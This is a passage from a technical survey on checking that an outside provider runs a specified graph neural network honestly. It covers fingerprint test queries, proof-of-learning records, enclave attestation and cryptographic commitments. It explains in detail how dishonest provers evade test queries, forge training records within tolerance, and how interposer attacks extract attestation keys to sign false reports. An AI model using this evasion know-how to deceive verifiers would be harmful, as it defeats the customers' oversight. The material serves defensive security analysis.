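For a list of 1,000 of Cora's 2,708 nodes and five fingerprint nodes, the formula gives a probability of (1,000/2,708)⁵, or about 0.7 percent. This approximation works well when the list is much longer than the set of fingerprint nodes. In the paper's example, with 100 nodes, a list of five and five fingerprint nodes, it gives about 1 in 3.2 million, while the exact probability is 1 in 75 million.

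A more serious problem is that the proof treats the attacker's list as a random selection of nodes. An attacker who knows the method would list the nodes with the highest scores, since the verifier also prefers them. The attacker then escapes if at least five of the verifier's candidates are on the list. For a list of the 1,000 highest-scoring nodes in Cora, the probabilities are:

| Candidates drawn by the verifier | Random list | List of highest-scoring nodes |
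|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 29% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 91% |
| 100 | 0.7% | More than 99.9% |

With 100 candidates, the attacker can use a shorter list. Listing the top 271 nodes, a tenth of the graph, is enough to escape detection about 98 percent of the time. Drawing fewer candidates makes the verifier's queries less predictable but also less sensitive. The verifier is safest when it draws only five, but then the score no longer affects which nodes are queried, and detection falls to the level of random choice.

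Wu and colleagues also simulated adaptive attackers. On Cora, an attacker who answered honestly about more than 2,500 nodes had a bypass rate of about 20 percent. The formula gives the same value for 20 fingerprint nodes and a list of 2,500, so the simulated attacker probably also chose nodes at random. An attacker who listed the highest-scoring nodes would have bypassed the check much more often.

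N should also be the number of nodes the verifier can choose from, which may be far smaller than the whole graph. If the owner gave an outside verifier only 100 nodes and an insider learns which ones, the insider can pass the test by answering honestly about just those 100.

For the inductive setting, Wu and colleagues push each fingerprint node towards a randomly chosen class. With c classes, they estimate the attacker's chance as (m_A/(c·N))^m_V, which is even smaller. This estimate assumes the attacker has to guess the fingerprint in advance, but the query includes the altered graph, so the attacker can calculate the node's score when the query arrives and use the correct model if the node is close to a border between classes. Some genuine queries would also go to the correct model, but the attacker could still give false answers to the rest.

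To prevent this, test queries have to be hard to distinguish from real ones. For deep models with a dishonest provider, *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) generates smoothly altered inputs around the model's decision boundary and aims to make them indistinguishable from normal queries. A transductive query looks ordinary by itself, but the provider can recognize it as a test from the choice of node, or from one account's repeated queries about nodes close to a boundary.

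Later work on GNN fingerprints is mostly about verifying ownership. *A Robust Watermark-based Fingerprint Framework for GNNs Ownership Verification* (2026) combines fingerprints with watermarks, which are patterns deliberately built into a model. *COPYCOP* (2026) describes random fingerprints that an owner can regenerate at any time, so a leak does no permanent damage. Integrity tests could also use regenerable fingerprints, but not the ones in *COPYCOP*, because those still match a copy whose embeddings have been rotated or rescaled, and an integrity test should detect such changes.

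### Attackers with only a few targets

An attacker who wants to clear ten fraudulent accounts can gain from false answers while answering almost every query honestly. If the attacker can give honest answers to suspected tests, they can just as easily use the correct model for every other account and give false answers only about those ten. Wu and colleagues argue that an attacker who is honest this often gains nothing, but that is true only when the goal is to ruin the model's accuracy.

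The scores don't help in this case, because the weights behind all the other answers are correct. The verifier can only detect the change by happening to query an altered node. In a graph the size of Cora, five random queries would include at least one of ten altered nodes less than 2 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance, the verifier would need to query about 700 of the 2,708 nodes and know the right answer for each.

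## Re-running recorded training steps

Digests, checksums and test queries all compare a deployed model with a reference that the verifier already accepts. If an outside provider also trained the model, there may be no such reference. The provider could have stopped training early to save money or used an altered graph, and the verifier could not tell from the finished weights. Retraining the model from scratch would not show whether this happened, because two correct runs can end with quite different weights.

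In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed checking the training run in short pieces. The prover saves the weights at regular intervals, and the verifier repeats the training from one saved point to the next. Two honest runs stay close together over such a short stretch. The method is meant for checking outsourced training and proving who owns a stolen model. Jia and colleagues tested it on image networks.

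### Recording and checking a run

A training step adjusts the weights once, using a batch of examples. An epoch is one pass through all the training data. The procedure is:

```
The prover records
  at every step        the numbers of the examples in the batch, a digest of
                       those examples, and settings such as the learning rate
  at every k-th step   a checkpoint (a copy of all the weights)

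The verifier
  1. checks that the first checkpoint is a legitimate starting point
  2. picks some of the intervals between checkpoints
  3. for each one, loads checkpoint W(t) and checks the digests of its batches
  4. repeats the k steps, which gives W'(t+k)
  5. rejects the record if W'(t+k) is further than a tolerance δ from W(t+k)
```

Jia and colleagues first test whether the starting weights look like fresh random numbers. Without this check, a prover could present someone else's finished model as a lucky random start and add a few steps of training. The test could tell trained weights from random ones after an average of seven training steps on one image network and after a single step on another. If training started from an earlier model, that model needs its own record.

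The verifier re-runs the largest weight changes in each epoch, because a forged record would probably contain unusually large ones. The verifier also has to compare the last checkpoint with the deployed weights, because the record could otherwise belong to a different model.

The training record of a small GNN takes up little space. A two-layer GCN for Cora with 16 hidden units has 1,433·16 + 16·7 = 23,040 weights, or about 92 KB at 32 bits each. Kipf and Welling trained for at most 200 steps, so saving the weights every ten steps gives 20 checkpoints and 1.8 MB. To continue from a checkpoint, the verifier also needs the two running averages that their training algorithm, Adam, keeps for each weight. Saving these raises the total to about 5.5 MB.

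Some recommendation GNNs also learn a separate vector for every node. On a large social network, these vectors can add tens of gigabytes to each checkpoint.

### The graph and the random draws

For an image network, the verifier can identify exactly what went into a step from the example numbers. A GNN's step also depends on the neighbours of the nodes in the batch, so the digests have to cover the neighbours' features and edges. If the graph changes every day, the prover has to keep the version used for training. For a social network with 28 billion friendships, listing the edges as pairs of 4-byte identifiers takes 224 GB.

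The record also has to fix the neighbour sampling. Suppose node 2 of the toy layer belongs to class 2, and a training step uses node 2 and one randomly drawn neighbour. With a learning rate of 0.1, the draw has a large effect on the step:

```
neighbour   scores   gradient for W                       distance W moves
node 1      [4,3]    [[0.731,-0.731], [0.731,-0.731]]     0.146
node 3      [8,6]    [[1.762,-1.762], [1.762,-1.762]]     0.352
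```

If the prover drew node 1 and the verifier draws node 3, their results differ by 0.206, even though both followed the procedure. A tolerance wide enough to allow for this would also accept a record in which the weights never moved if the verifier drew node 1, because that step moves them by only 0.146.

A recorded seed lets the verifier draw the same neighbours again if it runs the same version of the sampling program. Otherwise, the prover can record which neighbours were drawn. But a prover who chooses the seed can try many and keep the most convenient one. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a system for proving that a model has forgotten certain data, deals with a similar problem, in which a trainer forges updates by choosing the examples in each batch. It selects the batches with a verifiable random function, which produces random numbers that others can check and the trainer cannot manipulate.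 The same function could select the neighbours used in training a GNN.

### Checking without seeing the graph

The verifier needs the training data to repeat a step, which is a problem if the data are private. Jia and colleagues let the prover withhold the data until a check and then reveal only the batches involved. Their image networks trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps each, and by their formula, a verifier who repeated one step per epoch would still see about 40 percent of the examples. Kipf and Welling's GCN uses the whole graph in every step, so a single check would reveal the entire graph.

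*SecVerGSSL* (2024) addresses this problem for GCNs trained by self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. Many such methods make two randomly altered copies of the graph, for instance by deleting some edges, and train the network to give each node similar embeddings in both. A record of this training must also specify the random alterations.

The paper introduces PoGSSL, a proof of training that authenticates a model by checking whether its training process can be reproduced. The full system, SecVerGSSL, moves this check to cloud servers. The servers receive the training data and the proof in secret-shared form, with each number split into random-looking parts.

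The next example shows how servers can calculate with such parts. It splits the first feature of each toy node between two servers, and all sums keep only the last two digits:

```
                   node 1   node 2   node 3   sum
true value            1        0        2       3
server A's share     37       82       15      34
server B's share     64       18       87      69
```

Each server adds up its own shares without learning the features. Anyone who receives both results can add 34 and 69 to get 103, whose last two digits give 3, the correct neighbourhood sum for node 2.

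The servers in this example know which nodes to add. If the edges are secret too, the servers must exchange messages to multiply shared entries of S by shared features. Sen, Ma and Borcea (2025) hide both the features and the edges in CryptGNN, a system for running GNNs on outside servers. It protects the data even if all but one of the servers collude, but it assumes that every server follows the protocol. Secret sharing alone does not stop a server from returning a wrong share.

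SecVerGSSL requires at most 10.35 milliseconds and 65.98 KB per epoch for the verifier, and its verification accuracy was indistinguishable from that of a check on unencrypted data. At those rates, the verifier would need about two seconds and 13 MB for a run of 200 epochs. These figures exclude the servers' work.

### Why honest re-runs differ

A re-run on a GPU may not match the original exactly, even with the graph, seeds and settings fixed, because the order in which the GPU adds neighbours' values still varies. Suppose a node's three neighbours have the values 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1. Near 100 million, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 to either large number has no effect. The sum is 1 in the two orders that add the 1 last, and 0 in the other four.

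The differences are usually much smaller in practice, but each training step builds on the last. Shanmugavelu and colleagues removed every source of randomness except this kind of addition from the GraphSAGE experiment on Cora, and 1,000 ten-epoch runs still gave 1,000 different sets of weights. When they fixed the order of addition for inference but not for training, about 16 percent of the output values still varied, with a mean relative difference of about four parts in a million.

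The gap can become very large over a long run. Jia and colleagues measured it as a percentage of the distance between two independently trained models. For ResNet-20, an image network, the gap was 0.1 percent after they repeated a single step and 95.5 percent after they repeated all 78,000 steps with the same starting weights and batches. Restarting from a checkpoint removes the accumulated gap. One checkpoint per epoch was enough to keep it well below the distance between independently trained models, and many developers already save that often.

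A verifier can avoid needing a tolerance by fixing the order of additions. This worked for GraphSAGE on a single machine, though training took 2.7 times as long. On an NVIDIA H100 GPU, the fixed-order version of the operation that adds up neighbours took 161 microseconds instead of 12.8. Most of this slowdown seems to come from the software. Shanmugavelu and colleagues also wrote fixed-order programs for simple sums, and one of them was at most 8 percent slower than the fastest version on two NVIDIA GPUs. A Groq chip, which always works in a fixed order, performed the neighbour operation in 12 microseconds. But for another common GNN operation, PyTorch returned an error when the team requested a repeatable result.

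Image networks benefited less. PyTorch's repeatable operations reduced the gap for a full ResNet-20 run from 95.5 to 56.9 percent, but lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They did not reduce the gap for the larger ResNet-50. Exact re-runs therefore look more practical for small GNNs, at least when the prover and the verifier use the same kind of machine. The verifier could then compare digests of the checkpoints.

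If the verifier re-runs the steps on a different machine, it has to set a tolerance above the largest difference between honest runs and far below the distance between unrelated models. The right value for a GNN may depend on the graph. In tests on sums of random positive numbers, Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that the largest relative variation grew with the square root of the number of terms. If neighbour sums behave the same way, the relative variation would be about ten times as large for a node with 10,000 neighbours as for one with 100, and a verifier using a tolerance based on ordinary nodes could reject honest work on nodes with very many neighbours.

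### Records forged within the tolerance

A dishonest prover wants a record that passes the check but takes less computation to produce than the training it describes. A provider who trained on a poisoned graph, for example, could try to forge a record that names the correct graph. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as honest training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a group that includes all seven inventors of proof-of-learning, showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that it can take far less.

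Their first attack uses checkpoints on a straight line between some starting weights and the finished model's weights. The forged record gives a learning rate close to zero, so the verifier's re-run hardly changes the weights. If the checkpoints are close enough together, the re-run ends within the tolerance of the next checkpoint.

Two independently trained ResNet-20 models were about 71 apart, and the experiment's tolerance was about 0.57 (0.8 percent of that distance). If the starting weights are 70 from the finished model, dividing that distance into 200 equal intervals makes each one 0.35 long, which is below the tolerance. The attack passed even when the verifier re-ran every interval. Forging the checkpoints took about one arithmetic operation per weight and no training.

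The second attack exploits the verifier's rule of checking only the largest changes. In each epoch, the forger runs a few genuine training steps with a high learning rate and fills in the rest by interpolation. The genuine steps make the largest changes, so the verifier re-runs those and accepts the record. With five checks per epoch, the attack always succeeded.

An earlier attack altered the training examples so that the re-run changed the model's weights very little. Fang and colleagues found that it worked only with widely spaced checkpoints and a loose tolerance, settings that the verifier can refuse. Their own attacks do not depend on them.

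As a defence, they propose a tolerance that shrinks with the size of the update. If g is the recorded change in the weights and g′ is the change in the re-run, the verifier accepts the interval only if

```
|g - g'| < α · min(|g|, |g'|)
```

In the straight-line attack, |g| is 0.35 but |g′| is almost zero, so the allowed difference is too, and the record fails. With α = 1, this rule stopped every attack known at the time. Some forgery may still be possible, because g and g′ can point up to 60 degrees apart and pass. Fang and colleagues could not prove that any tolerance is the best possible, or that checking a subset of the steps is enough to validate the rest.

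### Committing first and sampling afterwards

Later systems fix the settings before training starts, so a forger cannot claim a convenient learning rate afterwards. They also choose the intervals at random after the prover has committed to the checkpoints. The commitment is the root of a Merkle tree, a single digest computed from the digests of many files. The prover can later reveal one checkpoint and show that it was among those files.

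Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, calculate what random selection achieves. If a share s of the intervals is fake and the verifier checks k of them, the record passes with a probability of at most

```
(1 - s)^k
```

The tests used three small networks, none of them a GNN. When a tenth of the run is faked and the verifier makes ten checks, the formula gives a forged record at most a 35 percent chance of passing. In the tests, between 31 and 49 percent of forged records passed, depending on the network, and the excess over 35 percent was mostly due to chance in the random selection of checks. To catch 95 percent of such records, the verifier would need 29 checks. When half of the run was faked, ten checks caught every forged record.

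One forged record passed even though the verifier checked an interval in which the prover had stopped training after 35 of its 50 steps. The error was 58 percent of the distance the weights moved in the re-run, below the 65 percent tolerance for that image network. Nguyen and colleagues set the tolerance from the verifier's own training run, and it ranged from 5 to 84 percent for image networks because their GPU arithmetic was not repeatable.

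That extra training run also makes the method slow. Re-running ten intervals took less than 1.5 seconds, but the whole verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a faster check based on gradient statistics, but it could not detect provers who copied the statistics from genuine steps.

If the verifier announces the randomly chosen intervals epoch by epoch, a prover who has seen all ten knows that the rest of the run won't be checked and can fake it. The intervals also have to be linked to each other and to the finished model. As described, SciCheck would let a prover submit genuine intervals from one run and the finished model from another.

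*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by using the end of each interval as the start of the next and tying the first and last checkpoints to the agreed starting model and the delivered one. It also compares gradients instead of weights. After re-running an interval, the verifier calculates the gradient at both the recorded and the repeated endpoint, using the same batch, and looks at how the differences are distributed, because a single overall distance could hide a large change to a few weights.

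To set the limits, Su and colleagues repeated honest training on ten kinds of GPU and tripled the largest differences they found. Without the tripling, the limits wrongly rejected at most 0.43 percent of honest steps. The tests covered language, image and image-generation models, but no GNNs. OVIG caught every attack tested, including skipped batches, reduced precision and an attack by someone who knew the limits and tried to stay within them. That last attack got past proof-of-learning even when the prover saved a checkpoint after every step. The random checks added 14.3 percent overhead to training, not counting the work of setting the limits.

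OVIG requires public training data, which rules out many social and financial graphs. Su and colleagues also exclude attacks on the optimiser's stored values, such as Adam's running averages, and deviations that do not show up in the gradients. Cryptographic proofs of training would need no such tolerance, but they still require too much computation for routine use on large models. Attested training requires less computation but relies on trusted hardware.

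Random checks work best against a prover who fakes much of the run. A prover who wants to plant a backdoor may need to alter only one interval, and in SciCheck's experiments, ten checks would have included that interval only 1.5 to 12 percent of the time. For the Cora network, the verifier can re-run all 20 intervals. Re-running every interval for a GNN that a company retrains daily would roughly double the company's training costs.

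## Hardware attestation of the running program

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, shields a program even from the machine's operating system. A customer who knew that the specified GNN was running in one would not have to repeat its arithmetic, so rounding differences between machines would not matter. The customer can confirm that it is running there through remote attestation, in which the processor signs a statement about the program it has loaded and the customer checks the signature.

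Intel's SGX isolates part of an application, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine. IBM's *Beyond bits and bytes* recommends TDX for existing software because the software doesn't need rewriting. TDX would therefore suit a GNN that depends on large libraries such as PyTorch and DGL.

### From loaded code to a signed report

Attestation takes five steps:

1. The processor hashes the program's code and initial settings as it loads them. The result is called the measurement.
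2. The verifier sends a fresh random number, the challenge.
3. The hardware puts the measurement and the challenge into a report and signs it with an attestation key. In SGX, a special enclave supplied by Intel does the signing.
4. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from that key to the chip's manufacturer, which shows that a genuine chip signed the report.
5. The verifier compares the challenge with the one it sent, and the measurement with an expected value.

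If everything matches, the verifier can send the program a secret, such as a key for decrypting the weights. Without the challenge, a provider could run the right program once, save the report and show it to every later customer.

The comparison in step 5 is only as reliable as the expected value. If the provider publishes the source code, the verifier can compile it and calculate the expected value. If the code is secret, the verifier needs an auditor who has read it, because otherwise a matching measurement shows only that the program has not changed.

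The measurement also describes only the start of the run. *Privacy-Preserving Inference in Machine Learning Services Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2019) explains that a remote party can verify the code and data in an SGX enclave immediately after initialisation. If the program later opens a malicious pickle file, code from that file could take control of the program without changing the measurement.

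### What a GNN's report has to cover

A GNN server usually loads its weights and graph as data after it starts, so the measurement doesn't include them. Intel's and AMD's reports have a 64-byte field that the program can fill as it likes. A 32-byte SHA-256 digest fits easily, and it can cover everything else that determines the answer. For the toy layer, a query about node 1 could run like this:

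```
customer    sends the query "node 1" and a fresh challenge c
enclave     loads the weights W and the graph G, and hashes both
            derives the sampling seed from c and the query
            computes the scores [4,3] and the answer "class 1"
            hashes the digests of W and G, the seed, the query,
              the answer and c into a single digest D
processor   signs a report with the program's measurement and D
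customer    checks the certificates and the measurement, recalculates D
              from the published digests of W and G, and compares
```

G stands for the node features as well as the edges. Suppose the program leaves G out of D, and the provider deletes the edge between nodes 1 and 2 before loading the graph:

```
                   specified graph    edge 1-2 deleted
row of S H         [1,1]              [1,0]
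scores             [4,3]              [1,2]
answer             class 1            class 2
```

The specified program used the specified weights to answer the right query, and a genuine chip signed the result. The customer's checks all pass, but node 1 is in the wrong class. Each of the other items also prevents a particular substitution:

| Item missing from the report | What a dishonest provider could do |
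|---|---|
| Weights | Load a smaller or poisoned model |
| Sampling code and seed | Repeat the query until a random draw of neighbours gives the preferred answer |
| Query | Return the answer for a different node |
| Answer | Change the class after it leaves the enclave |

The sampling code is normally part of the measured program. If the program derives its seed from the customer's challenge, repeating the query gives the same draw.

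In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes a similar record for a language model that helps score grant applications. A signed, timestamped bundle links digests of the original application and the cleaned-up input to the model, the scoring rules and the output. An auditor can then check which model and rules produced a score without seeing the model or the rules. Bicakci stresses that the bundle cannot show that the score was fair.

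Generating a hardware report for every query would be slow. The program can instead create a signing key inside the enclave, put the key's digest in one report at startup, and sign each later answer with that key. Each signed answer must still include the current graph digest, because the graph may change while the program runs.

The customer also needs to know which graph digest to expect. For a graph rebuilt every day, this is the latest signed digest. The customer still needs it if the stored graph is encrypted. *Verifiable, Efficient and Confidentiality-Preserving Graph Search with Transparency* (2025) describes sealing, in which an SGX enclave stores data encrypted with a key that only that enclave can use. This stops the provider from editing the graph, but last month's sealed graph still decrypts correctly. Running the construction program in a TEE as well would show that it followed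 the specified rule, but not that the provider had supplied all the friendships or transactions.

Attesting only the GNN may also leave part of the service unattested. In the friend-recommendation system described earlier, the separate ranking program would need its own attestation report and would have to check a signature on every embedding it read.

### GNNVault: real edges inside, most of the computation outside

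In *Graph in the Vault*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) present GNNVault, which uses SGX to hide a GNN's edges and most valuable weights from the owner of the device it runs on. Their processor reserved 128 MB of memory for SGX, of which only 96 MB was usable. The main part of each of the three models they timed needed well over 128 MB, so they split the network in two.

The larger part, the backbone, runs outside the enclave. It is a GCN trained on public node features and a substitute graph, which joins each node to the two nodes with the most similar features. The smaller part, the rectifier, runs inside the enclave with the real edges. It corrects the backbone's embeddings in further GCN layers. Only the final class label leaves the enclave. The class scores stay inside because they can reveal edges.

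Ding and colleagues tried three ways of connecting the parts. A parallel rectifier receives the output of each backbone layer at the matching layer of its own. A cascaded rectifier receives all the outputs together at the start, and a series rectifier receives only the final embeddings. The table shows accuracy in percent. The original is a GCN of the same shape as the backbone, but with the real edges:

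| Graph | Original | Backbone alone | Parallel | Cascaded | Series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.4 | 60.2 | 78.8 | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| CiteSeer | 65.2 | 60.3 | 70.1 | 69.0 | 68.7 |
| PubMed | 77.1 | 66.6 | 75.2 | 73.6 | 75.1 |
| Computer (products) | 75.5 | 56.6 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 78.2 |
| Photo (products) | 83.7 | 68.3 | 84.9 | 85.1 | 84.2 |
| CoraFull (a larger Cora) | 59.5 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 55.8 | 58.0 |

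The paper's claim that GNNVault loses less than 2 percent accuracy is correct for the parallel design, but the series design lost 2.2 percentage points on Cora and the cascaded design lost 3.7 on CoraFull. On three graphs, GNNVault was more accurate than the original model, perhaps because the rectifier adds layers.

On a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-7700, the enclave used at most 41.6 MB of memory. The series design was the fastest, but it still took 52 to 131 percent longer than an unprotected GNN on the same processor. The design that loses the least accuracy isn't always the fastest.

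GNNVault hid the edges well from an attacker who compared the embeddings visible outside the enclave. On Cora, the best of six similarity measures distinguished connected from unconnected pairs of nodes with an AUROC of 0.972 for the unprotected GNN, 0.765 for GNNVault, and 0.754 for a network that never used the edges.

Ding and colleagues assume that the attacker is curious but does not alter anything. A dishonest provider could alter the backbone's output, and the rectifier would accept it. The toy layer can serve as the rectifier, with S and W inside the enclave and H arriving from outside. If the provider sends [2,0] instead of [0,1] for node 2, node 1's scores become [3,6] and its predicted class changes to class 2. An attestation report would still correctly show that the genuine rectifier had used the real edges.

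In the transductive setting, the owner can close this gap with little overhead. The features, substitute graph and backbone are all fixed, so the correct embeddings do not change between updates. The owner can compute them once and store their digest in the enclave, which then hashes the embeddings it receives and compares the result with the stored digest. At 32 numbers per node, Cora's embeddings take about 350 KB. The provider has to send the owner's stored file, because recomputed embeddings might round differently and fail the comparison.

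If the features change with each query, there is no stored file to compare. The enclave then has to check the backbone's arithmetic.

### Slalom and an untrusted graphics processor

Slalom, the system by Tramèr and Boneh described in the section on checksums, was an early solution to this problem for image networks. Its enclave leaves the large multiplications to an untrusted GPU and tests the results with Freivalds' check.

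Slalom can also hide the inputs from the GPU. The enclave adds a random mask to the inputs before sending them, and subtracts the mask's contribution from the result. With node 1's features from the toy layer, keeping only the last two digits of every number:

```
features [1,0] + mask [37,64]      = [38,64]    sent to the GPU
[38,64] times W                    = [30,40]    returned by the GPU
[37,64] times W                    = [29,38]    calculated in advance
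[30,40] - [29,38]                  = [1,2]      correct row of H W
```

Multiplying the mask by W takes as long as the original multiplication, but the enclave can do it before the query arrives. Each mask is safe to use only once.

Masking works for H W, where W is not secret from the GPU. It does not hide the edges in the next step, because the GPU needs S to add up the neighbours. If the edges are secret, the enclave has to do this step itself. Whether that is practical depends on the graph. For each output feature of a node, the enclave would do one operation per neighbour and one for the node itself, while the GPU would do one per input feature. In the first layer of a GCN on Cora, that is about 5 operations against 1,433, so the GPU could do more than 99 percent of the work.

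The large social network described earlier has about 290 entries per row of S. With 128 features per node, adding up neighbours would be roughly 70 percent of the work unless the program sampled them. The enclave could hand over only the remaining 30 percent to the GPU. If the edges are public, though, the GPU can do both multiplications and the enclave can check both.

Slalom's published tests did not include GNNs, but its checks suit ordinary graph convolutions well, and attention networks less so.

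### Attestation of graphics processors

Newer GPUs have their own protected mode, which removes much of the need for Slalom. NVIDIA introduced this mode with its Hopper generation (*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, 2025). In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA lists Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs as supported and says that models can run on them without code changes.

According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the manufacturer fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU, and software never has access to it. NVIDIA's attestation service compares the signed evidence with a manifest of known-good values. The check usually happens once, at startup, so it does not delay individual answers.

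A protected GPU depends on a TEE in the main processor, which sends it the program and data over an encrypted connection. In documentation dated June 2026, Intel (2026) describes a service that verifies the TEE and GPU together. It checks the TDX evidence itself, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA and combines the results. One request can cover up to eight GPUs, and supported GPU models include the H100 and B200. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel's service issues no result, although operators can run part of NVIDIA's verification locally.

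The GPU section of Intel's sample result lists the chip type, the driver and firmware versions, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. It contains nothing about a model's weights or a graph. NVIDIA defines its manifests as lists of known-good firmware, drivers and other software, so checking against them would not reveal a missing edge in the graph. The GNN program in the main processor's TEE therefore has to hash the weights and graph and put the digest in its own report.

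NVIDIA measured the slowdown with Qwen3.5, a language model with 397 billion parameters. Protection reduced throughput by 1.0 to 7.5 percent, depending on input length and the number of simultaneous requests. The reduction for a GNN could well be larger. NVIDIA attributes the slowdown to a delay each time the GPU starts a task and to slower transfers from the main processor, and the delay in starting tasks matters more when tasks are small.

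A small GCN needs little GPU computation per task, while sampling on a large graph moves a lot of data. A query that samples 25 neighbours and then 10 neighbours of each can involve 276 nodes. At 128 features per node, that is 141 KB, compared with about 4 KB for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Keeping all the features in GPU memory would avoid most of these transfers.

### Attacks on memory and attestation keys

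In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can undermine attestation cheaply. Most of these attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module.

Battering RAM redirected memory accesses on servers with the older DDR4 memory, which let the attacker read and change protected data. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the board it used costs less than 50 euros. WireTap only observed DDR4 memory traffic and cost about $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). Intel acknowledges that attackers can use either method against SGX attestation keys.

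The third attack worked on current servers with DDR5 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes extracting an attestation key from an Intel machine whose security status was fully up to date, using equipment costing less than $1,000. The weakness is that the processor always encrypts the same data at the same location in the same way, so an observer can recognise repeated values. With the key, the researchers could sign any SGX or TDX report. They also passed the NVIDIA check by presenting another computer's attestation as their own, while running GPU programs without any protection.

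A provider with such a key could forge every line of the sequence for node 1. The customer would see the right measurement, weights and graph in the report, even if the provider had made up the answer.

*TEE.fail* reads memory without changing it. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated an interposer with $159 worth of parts that makes DDR5 memory silently drop chosen writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to replace the measurement of a virtual machine they controlled with that of a trusted one, and the hardware signed the false report. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls it the first attack of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. In principle, dropped writes could also leave old edges in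 memory after the program had hashed the updated graph.

These weaknesses result partly from a decision to support more memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier SGX design, for personal computers, protected up to 512 MB, while the server design protects up to 1 TB but no longer guarantees that data is unaltered and up to date. The edges of the social network above take up 224 GB, so they fit only in the server design. GNNVault's tests used the earlier design.

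Intel does not plan to treat WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, because its memory encryption was never meant to stop attackers with physical access. Intel takes the same position on the DDR5 attack in *TEE.fail* (2025). In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, AMD (2025) also says physical attacks are out of scope and that it plans no mitigation. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

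Intel recommends a stronger memory-integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode would stop attackers from using DDRop to tamper with other customers' virtual machines, but not from using it to forge the measurement of their own virtual machine, which is all a dishonest provider needs to do.

Intel also advises customers to find out how well a machine's owner protects it physically. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that a chip is in a secure data centre, or accept only chips on an approved list. These measures are reasonable protection if the GNN's provider rents servers from a large cloud company, since the provider would need help from someone inside the data centre to tamper with them. They do little for a customer whose provider owns the servers and can open them at any time.

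Some attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack disclosed in April 2026, in which a malicious cloud host could forge SEV-SNP reports through software alone. AMD accepted this one as a vulnerability and issued firmware updates, so a verifier should reject reports that show an old firmware version.

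A client can check a legitimate TEE and still send its data to a compromised one. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* covers research on this attack, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a compromised server diverts the client's connection. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Signing each answer with a key named in the report should still protect the answer, as long as that key stays secret, but the diverted query would no longer be private.

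### Memory access patterns and a combined design

Encryption hides what is in memory but not always which parts a program reads. To update node 1 of the toy graph, a simple program reads the features of nodes 1 and 2. Anyone who can see which rows it reads learns that the two nodes share an edge. With 16 hidden features of 4 bytes each, a node's row takes 64 bytes. This is the size of a cache line, the smallest block that current Intel and AMD processors normally fetch from memory.

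AMD's *TDXRay* discusses a research tool that traces the memory accesses of TDX virtual machines down to single cache lines. AMD regards such techniques as known and out of scope for its own product's protections. GNNVault also leaves them out of scope, so it could still leak the edges it was built to hide.

A program can hide its memory access pattern by reading every node's row for every node, whether or not an edge connects the two. On Cora, this means processing 7.3 million entries of S instead of about 13,600, roughly 540 times as many. *How Would Oblivious Memory Boost Graph Analytics on Trusted Processors?* (2025) examines a hardware alternative, in which trusted processors would have some memory whose access pattern outsiders cannot see.

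In *A Hybrid Secure Computation Framework for Graph Neural Networks* (2021), several data holders train a GNN together through multi-party computation, a family of methods that includes secret sharing. A central server assists them, and every participant runs its part of the protocol in an SGX enclave. The framework does not rely on SGX for secrecy, because an attacker who reads an enclave's memory sees only encrypted data.

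SGX makes sure that all participants follow the protocol, which secret sharing alone cannot do. It also needs less communication than purely cryptographic protection against cheating. On public datasets, the framework performed about as well as ordinary GNNs.

The design assumes that attacks on SGX can expose data but not compromise integrity. That was reasonable given the side-channel attacks known in 2021, but an attestation key is itself secret data. Someone who extracts one, as Chuang and colleagues did, can run a modified program outside any enclave and still present a valid report. The other participants would then have no more protection against cheating than multi-party computation alone provides.

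## Cryptographic proofs of the computation

A cryptographic proof lets a customer check an answer without trusting the provider's hardware or seeing its data. The provider first publishes short values that commit it to a particular set of weights and a particular graph, then attaches a proof to each answer. If an answer does not follow from those weights and that graph, the provider has almost no chance of producing a proof that passes.

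The main drawback is the provider's extra work. The overhead of generating a proof is typically a thousand or more times the original computation, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026).

### Committing to the weights and the graph

A digest binds the provider to a file, but it can also give the contents away. The toy graph has three pairs of nodes that could share an edge, so only eight graphs are possible, and anyone could hash all eight to see which one matches. A commitment prevents this by mixing in a random number ρ that the provider keeps secret:

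```
com = Commit(data; ρ)
```

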